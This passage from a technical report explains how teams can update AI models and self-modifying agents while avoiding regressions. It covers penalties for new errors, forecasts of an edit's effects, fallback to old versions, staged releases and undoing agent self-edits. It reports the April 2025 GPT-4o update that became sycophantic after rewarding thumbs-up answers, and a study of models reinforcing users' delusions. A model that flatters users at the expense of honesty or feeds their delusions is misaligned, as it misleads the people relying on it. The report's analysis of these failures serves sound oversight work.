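The old results also make the new version look better than it is, because the team used them to select it and some of its fixes were probably luck. Cai and colleagues therefore collect a new sample of tasks after each adoption and label them with the new version's results. After a rejection, the team can reuse the sample only if it still represents users' tasks and has not influenced the next proposal. The team should keep the same reference version throughout and run it on the new tasks too.

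An agent that updates itself every night probably won't produce enough newly graded tasks to test each update on a fresh sample. The team could instead collect a week's edits and test them together as one candidate. That would mean about 50 decisions a year instead of 365, with seven times as many new tasks for each. The test would also cover conflicts among that week's edits, and users would have fewer changes to get used to. But good edits would arrive up to a week later, and one bad edit could hold back the rest until someone identified it.

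## Reducing new errors and undoing bad updates

An acceptance rule filters updates but doesn't improve them. A team can also change how it produces updates so that they cause fewer new errors, limit how many users encounter the remaining errors, and restore the old version when an update goes wrong.

### Training with a penalty for new errors

The usual training loss takes no account of what the old model got right. Bansal and colleagues add a term that does:

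total loss = ordinary loss + λ × dissonance

For each training example, dissonance equals the new model's ordinary loss if the old model got the example right, and zero otherwise. Setting λ to 2 triples the weight of the examples the old model got right, as if each appeared three times in the training data. If a team has already decided that a break does three times as much harm as a fix does good, 2 is a natural starting value for λ.

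Microsoft retrained its classifiers for predicting reoffending, hospital deaths and loan defaults with different values of λ, the weight given to the penalty on new errors, and plotted performance against compatibility. The curves are fairly flat at first, so a moderate λ prevents some new errors with little loss of performance. Further along, each gain in compatibility reduces performance more. Microsoft concludes that a team can at least choose a more compatible update "without significant loss in accuracy". The extra computation is small, because the old model only has to run once over the training data. But the penalty applies only to training examples, so it makes new errors on other cases less likely without ruling them out.

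*Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) gives the example of a doctor who mainly examines moles on faces. Retraining with the penalty makes this doctor more likely to keep trusting the system, but lowers overall accuracy. A team could lose less accuracy by applying the penalty only to face moles, so that retraining could still change the system's predictions for all other cases.

### When imitation preserves mistakes

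Bansal and colleagues also tried training the new model to match the old model's probabilities. This can preserve the old model's mistakes. Suppose the right answer is yes, but the old model gave yes a probability of only 0.2. For that example alone, the total loss is lowest when the new model gives yes a probability of

(1 + 0.2λ) / (1 + λ)

With λ at 1, this is 0.6, and the new model gets the answer right. With λ at 3, it is 0.4, so the new model repeats the old mistake even though the training data contains the right answer.

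A stricter version imitates the old model only where it was right. This avoids copying mistakes but still copies the old model's uncertainty about correct answers. If the old model gave the right answer a probability of 0.6, then with λ at 1 the best value for the new model is 0.8, whereas the dissonance penalty would keep pushing it toward 1. All these methods except full imitation require knowing which of the old model's answers were right, and they all preserve its lucky guesses along with its real abilities.

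Researchers have since tried other ways to reduce new errors. Yan and colleagues used focused distillation and ensembles for image classifiers, and Echterhoff and colleagues' MUSCLE method trains a compatibility adapter for language models.

| Method | How it reduces breaks | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Focused distillation | The new model learns to match the old one's outputs, mainly on cases the old one got right | Running the old model over the training data; the new model may inherit some of its doubts |
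| Ensemble | Several models answer together, which averages out the quirks of any one training run | Every request runs through several models |
| Weight interpolation | The final weights lie part of the way between the old and new ones | Little computation, but both models need the same architecture, and some of the improvement may disappear |
| Compatibility adapter | A small added set of weights keeps the new model closer to the old one's correct answers | Another round of training for each update |

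An agent that retrains its own adapter every night already has the old adapter and a record of which attempts succeeded, so the dissonance penalty or focused distillation would probably be the easiest to add.

### Preserving old abilities during self-updates

The capability-preserving evolution of Yu and colleagues extends the idea of a penalty to all four channels of self-update. The agent looks for the update with the lowest value of

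loss on new tasks + λ × Ω

where Ω measures how far the update departs from whatever supported the old abilities. For weights, Ω is half the sum of each weight's squared change multiplied by its importance to earlier tasks. An update can then change unimportant weights freely but pays heavily for changing important ones.

In the earlier example of an agent with two settings, the old loss has a curvature of 10 along one setting and 0.1 along the other. Suppose the loss on the new tasks has a slope of 1 and a curvature of 1 along both. If λ is 1 and importance equals the old curvature, the best step for each setting is 1 / (1 + importance).

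| | Sharply curved setting | Flatter setting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step without the penalty | 1.00 | 1.00 | |
| Step with the penalty | 0.09 | 0.91 | |
| Damage to old tasks without the penalty | 5.00 | 0.05 | 5.05 |
| Damage to old tasks with the penalty | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Gain on new tasks without the penalty | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Gain on new tasks with the penalty | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.58 |

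The penalty avoids 98% of the damage but gives up 42% of the gain. Real updates could do better or worse, depending on how much the old and new tasks rely on the same weights and how well the agent can estimate each weight's importance.

Workflows are text and have no curvature to measure, so the method instead summarises the starting workflow's main objectives, output rules and ways of avoiding failure, and gives this summary to the model that rewrites the workflow. For skills, it merges entries instead of just replacing old ones.

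In the customer-service experiment, the workflows that evolved this way beat the ordinary ones in nine of 12 comparisons and tied in the other three. The comparisons covered three companies, simple and complex tasks, and two models that rewrote the workflows. With GPT-5.1, the preserving workflows solved 33.4% of the complex tasks on average, against 23.9% for the ordinary ones, so protecting old abilities didn't reduce the gain on new tasks. Most of that difference came from the simulated shop, where the preserving workflows scored 45.3% and the ordinary ones 20.3%. Both methods used the same number of rewrites, so the extra computation was probably small. The advantage was much smaller for skills and weights.

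This method can also preserve mistakes. If the starting workflow always asks customers an unnecessary question, the summary may list that question as behaviour to keep. Someone should check the summary against the tasks the old agent completed.

A simpler precaution is to give each new rule a narrower scope. The database advice that spread to other tasks could have begun "when answering a database question", and a check for missing tests could run only when the job is to write tests. A narrow rule takes little extra work to write, but the agent has to recognise when it applies. If two types of task look alike but need opposite behaviour, the rule has to state the condition that separates them rather than just name the type of task, such as "if the customer has left out a required detail, ask for it; otherwise, go ahead".

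### Predicting which tasks an edit will affect

Full tests are slow and expensive, so it helps to find likely problems before running them. Xie, Xu and Jiang (2026), in *Predict Before You Modify*, add a forecasting step to an agent that rewrites its own code:

1. The agent drafts a change.
2. A forecaster, which is a program that calls a language model, reads the draft, the current agent and past results. It then estimates how the changed agent will do on each task.
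3. If the predicted average score is below the current agent's score, the agent sees the forecasts and revises the draft once.
4. The system tests the result whatever the forecast, and uses the outcomes to improve the forecaster.

The starting agent solved 16.27% of 166 coding tasks that played no part in its evolution. Agents that evolved with forecasts gained a median of 13.25 percentage points on these tasks, compared with 5.42 points for agents that evolved without forecasts.

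The forecasts and revisions use extra tokens, which account for much of the apparent advantage. Xie and colleagues measured the best score found so far, averaged over the run. This average was 46% higher with forecasts after the same number of rounds, but only 10.9% higher for the same number of tokens. The forecaster improved only modestly with experience. Its rewritten versions predicted later outcomes more accurately in 19 of 28 comparisons, and a result at least that good would occur by chance about 4% of the time.

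These figures measure scores and don't count broken tasks, and a forecast triggers a revision only when it predicts a lower average. In the example with 1,000 tasks, a perfect forecast would predict a rise from 800 passes to 850, so the agent would not have to revise the edit even though it breaks 40 tasks. To reduce regressions, a team could request a revision whenever the forecast shows that a protected case is likely to break.

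Forecasts also help only with the tasks they cover. AHE, one of the methods in the coding-agent experiments, records a forecast of which tasks each edit will fix or break and later checks it. Its agent still stopped fixing bugs successfully after it moved on to writing tests, presumably because the forecasts no longer covered bug fixing.

### Sending risky cases to the old version

If an update is better overall but breaks some cases, a team can keep both versions and send only the risky requests to the old one. This is called selective fallback, and it requires a way to recognise a risky request without knowing the right answer.

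Sheng and Lu tested several possible signals on their updates of small open models. One was the new model's confidence in its answer. Others compared the old and new models, for example by measuring how much lower the probability of the new model's answer was under the old model than under the new one.

No signal was best across all tasks and updates. Confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions and was usually enough for the simpler maths problems. The comparisons between versions helped most often on harder maths and code, though not for every update. Combining several of these comparisons rarely beat the best one alone.

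The signals also become weaker in realistic use. Among the MMLU-Pro questions that the old model got right, the new model's confidence identified the ones it got wrong with a score of 0.82 to 0.85, where 0.5 is chance. But a deployed system doesn't know which questions the old model would get right. Across all questions, the score was only 0.59 to 0.63, probably because the new model is also unsure about many questions that both versions get wrong.

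Sheng and Lu then simulated a fallback system that sent the riskiest 10% of requests to the old model. The change in accuracy below is for a signal that compares the old and new models.

| Update and test | Breaks caught by comparing versions | Breaks caught by confidence | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2→2.5, simpler maths | 26.7% | 40.0% | −0.3 points |
| Llama 3→3.1, programming (MBPP) | 30.8% | 15.4% | 0.0 points |
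| Gemma 1.1→2, programming (HumanEval) | 29.4% | 0.0% | +1.8 points |

Comparing versions caught more of the breaks than choosing requests at random, which would catch about 10%. But it also sent the old model some requests that only the new one could handle. In the Qwen trial, it repaired 12 broken answers and lost about 16 that the update had fixed. The only clear gain, for Gemma, came from about three tasks out of 164. Sheng and Lu also picked the signals after seeing how they performed, so a team choosing one in advance would probably do worse.

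Fallback is difficult when an update is a large improvement. In the running example, a team that sends a random 10% of the 1,000 tasks to the old version can expect to repair 4 of the 40 breaks but lose 9 of the 90 fixes. To raise the total score, the signal used to choose tasks for fallback must select breaks at more than 2.25 times the rate at which it selects fixes. A lower ratio is enough if a break does more harm than a fix does good.

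Comparing versions also takes more compute, because the old model has to run on every request, rather than on only a tenth of them as it does when confidence is the only signal. Some of these signals also depend on internal values that are unavailable for many commercial models.

A fixed rule that assigns each kind of task to the old or new version may be more practical for an agent. If a test shows that an update breaks half the payroll tasks and nothing else, the team can send all payroll work to the old version until it repairs the fault, without predicting which tasks will fail. This works only for losses that the team already knows about and can describe.

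### Staged release and monitoring

In a staged release, a small share of users gets the update first. This limits the harm from a fault, but a rare fault can take a long time to appear. Suppose an online shop's agent handles 10,000 requests a day, and an update breaks a kind of refund that makes up 1 in 2,000 requests. If 5% of customers have the new version, it handles about 500 requests a day, and it will take about 12 days for the fault to have a 95% chance of occurring at least once. Over that time, the fault will affect about three customers on average, compared with 60 if everyone had received the update at once.

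A team whose agent updates every night can't test each change this way for 12 days. It could stage one combined update every few weeks, or let low-risk changes through faster. Each customer should stay on one version during the trial, because a customer who keeps switching can't learn when to rely on either version.

Monitoring works best when the team compares customers on the new version with customers still on the old one, because ordinary changes in demand then affect both groups. For each kind of task, the team can count how often people correct the agent, repeat a request, reverse a payment or ask for a human. Satisfaction ratings are useful but can be misleading, because users may rate a pleasant but wrong answer highly.

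### Pinned versions

A team that builds an agent on a commercial model may receive updates it never chose. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk et al., 2026) examined how ChatGPT models respond to users with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. It tested an API endpoint that always serves the latest chat version of GPT-5. In August 2025, an earlier project found about ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour at this endpoint. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the test in October with the same 14 opening prompts, helpful behaviour outweighed harmful behaviour by a similar factor.

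Fourteen conversations per test is a small sample, and the August results came from separate work. But GPT-4o behaved similarly in both months, so a difference in method is less likely to have caused the reversal.

Pinning means using one fixed version of a model until the team decides to switch, which lets the team run its regression suite before a change takes effect. But pinning delays improvements. In this case the later behaviour was better, so a team that had pinned the August version would have kept the worse behaviour. Providers also eventually retire old versions, so pinning only gives a team more time to prepare.

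An agent with a pinned model can still change if it can rewrite its prompts, skills or memory. For work where the agent's behavior must stay the same, the team has to pin those too.

A model's behaviour can also depend on how users reach it. Kirgis and colleagues found nearly twice as much harmful behaviour from GPT-4o when programs called it directly as when people used it through ChatGPT. A team should therefore test and monitor the whole system its users interact with.

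### Telling users what changed

When avoiding new errors would lower accuracy too much, Microsoft recommends explaining to users how the system has changed. There is some evidence that explanations help, but little evidence that a notice without an explanation does.

In the ball-collecting experiment by Solomon and colleagues, participants who received only a text notice after each update finished with agents that scored an average of 8.11. Those who saw the old and new versions on the board where the two versions' scores differed most finished with agents that scored an average of 9.77. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the notices, because the notice-only group had to accept every update, while the others could reject bad ones.

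A third group could also reject updates but watched the two versions on a randomly chosen board. Their agents scored 9.02, significantly less than 9.77, so the choice of board mattered. At the end, participants chose whether they or their agent would play for a cash bonus. Among those who had seen the most revealing boards, participants who chose their agent had better agents than those who played themselves. The other groups showed no such difference.

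Solomon and colleagues also cite a study by Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves in which just telling people about an update helped restore their trust after failures. Restoring trust is an improvement only if the new version is reliable enough to justify it.

A good notice should therefore describe what changed on a specific kind of task. The online shop might tell its staff: "The agent now refunds damaged items without asking for a photo. It also makes more mistakes with gift-card refunds, so please check those." Staff can act on this more easily than on an announcement that the agent has improved. But a notice can cover only the regressions the team has found, and an agent that changes every night could send more notices than staff would read.

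### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A bad update can pass its tests, as happened with the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew for being too flattering and agreeable. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes how the company reviewed the update and why it went ahead with the release.

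The update combined several changes, including new ways to use feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial alone. One change rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. This resembles the harness edits that passed their tests separately but did harm together.

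OpenAI's standard test results, including those for the model's behaviour, generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. But none of the release tests measured sycophancy, the tendency to please the user at the expense of honesty or good advice. The user trial was a poor substitute for such a test because people often like being agreed with. Sycophancy may even have raised the scores OpenAI used to judge the update.

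Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but they didn't name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results than to the testers' impressions and released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

| Date (2025) | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI began releasing the update |
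| Friday 25 April | It completed the release |
| Sunday 27 April | It concluded that the model was misbehaving, and changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm |
| Monday 28 April | It began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours |

The release reached everyone in two days, which left too little time for much monitoring along the way. Changing the system prompt was a useful stopgap because it was faster than a full rollback, but a hurried change like this can also introduce new errors.

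Afterwards, OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also said that behavioural problems, such as unreliability or an unsuitable personality, could now block a release even if user trials looked good and the only evidence was a tester's judgement. It planned to offer some updates to volunteers first, give more weight to hands-on testing, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected its effects to be subtle.

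Letting testers' impressions block a release will sometimes delay a good update. OpenAI doesn't report how often earlier warnings like this were groundless, so it is hard to judge how much delay to expect. A reasonable compromise is to treat such a warning as a reason for more testing. Before this release, OpenAI could have asked the testers for examples of what felt wrong and turned them into test cases.

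### Why restoring files may not restore the agent

OpenAI could return to a complete earlier model. Undoing an agent's self-update can be harder, because the agent may have changed several connected parts and made useful edits since then.

*EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an edit that raises a time limit from 30 seconds to 60. To undo the edit, the system must have saved the old value. If the setting did not exist before the edit, the system must delete it instead. An undo procedure that always writes "30" would therefore restore some copies of the agent correctly but not others.

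A language model wrote edits for 600 tasks, along with a procedure for undoing each one. Each test put the simulated harness into a certain state, applied the edit, ran the undo procedure and checked whether the harness had returned to that state. An edit had to pass in all 10 development states and in at least 19 of the 20 states in each of two hidden sets.

Of the 600 edits, 122 didn't do what the task required. Another 197 worked but failed the recovery test, which is 41% of the 478 working edits. The failure rate depended heavily on what the edit changed:

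| What the edit changed | Working edits | Failed the recovery test |
|---|---|---|
| Settings | 96 | 0 |
| Event listeners (code that runs when something happens) | 100 | 9 (9%) |
| Several parts at once | 60 | 31 (52%) |
| Tools | 85 | 47 (55%) |
| Files and other resources | 61 | 35 (57%) |
| Middleware (code that processes requests in a set order) | 76 | 75 (99%) |

These rates partly reflect the limited set of undo commands. With the original commands, a separate program with full information about each edit could recover only 48 of the 197 failures. It could recover 191 with a larger set that could restore the order of middleware and the contents of files. The language model repaired 180 with the larger set, in up to four attempts. The 41% shows that an agent can make a useful change without being able to undo it, but it is not a general estimate of how many self-updates are irreversible.

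Checking only a few starting states can make an undo procedure look safer than it is. In a later test on 300 new tasks, checking two states gave a false-positive rate of 16.8%. Checking 20 states cut the rate to zero, but the share of tasks for which the system found an acceptable procedure also fell, from 49.7% to 35.0%.

A team may also want to undo one edit while keeping a later one. Sah and colleagues compared three ways of doing this:

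| Method | Successes when the later edit changed a different part | Successes when it changed the same part |
|---|---|---|
| Restore a snapshot of the whole harness | 0 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| Restore only the values that the first edit changed | 300 of 300 | 159 of 300 |
| Run the model's undo procedure | 243 of 300 | 131 of 300 |

Restoring a full snapshot always fails this test because it also erases the later edit. The best method was to save the old values of whatever an edit is about to change, which worked better than the model-written procedures that the paper proposes. A team should therefore save those values before every edit, and also keep full snapshots for when it wants to discard every change since a certain date.

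Even the best method failed in nearly half the cases where both edits changed the same part. If one edit adds a step to a list and a later edit adds another, restoring the old list removes both. An undo can also break a later edit that depends on the first, such as a skill that uses a newly added tool. The team should rerun its regression suite after a selective undo, as it would for any other update.

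Restoring an earlier version of the weights is easy, but removing the effect of a single update is hard. An agent that trains an adapter every night can go back to Tuesday's saved adapter, but it loses everything it learned on later nights. Removing only Wednesday's training would usually mean starting from Tuesday's adapter and repeating the training from Thursday onward.

Some effects of a bad update occur outside the agent. Sah and colleagues did not model outside services, and they note that irreversible effects have to be compensated for rather than undone. If a faulty refund skill has paid the wrong people, restoring the earlier skill stops further wrong payments but doesn't recover the money. To find the affected customers, the team needs a log of which version of the agent took each outside action. The same log can identify notes that the agent wrote while the faulty version was running.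 Otherwise, the agent might get its old refund skill back but keep a note in memory that quick refunds lead to good ratings.

A rollback is also an update, so it can cause regressions. Undoing the update in the running example would restore the 40 tasks it broke but break the 90 it fixed. Soon after a release, few people rely on those 90, so rolling back does little harm. After several months, some users will have stopped checking the agent's results on them, and sending only the 40 broken kinds of task to the old version may be safer than restoring that version for everyone.
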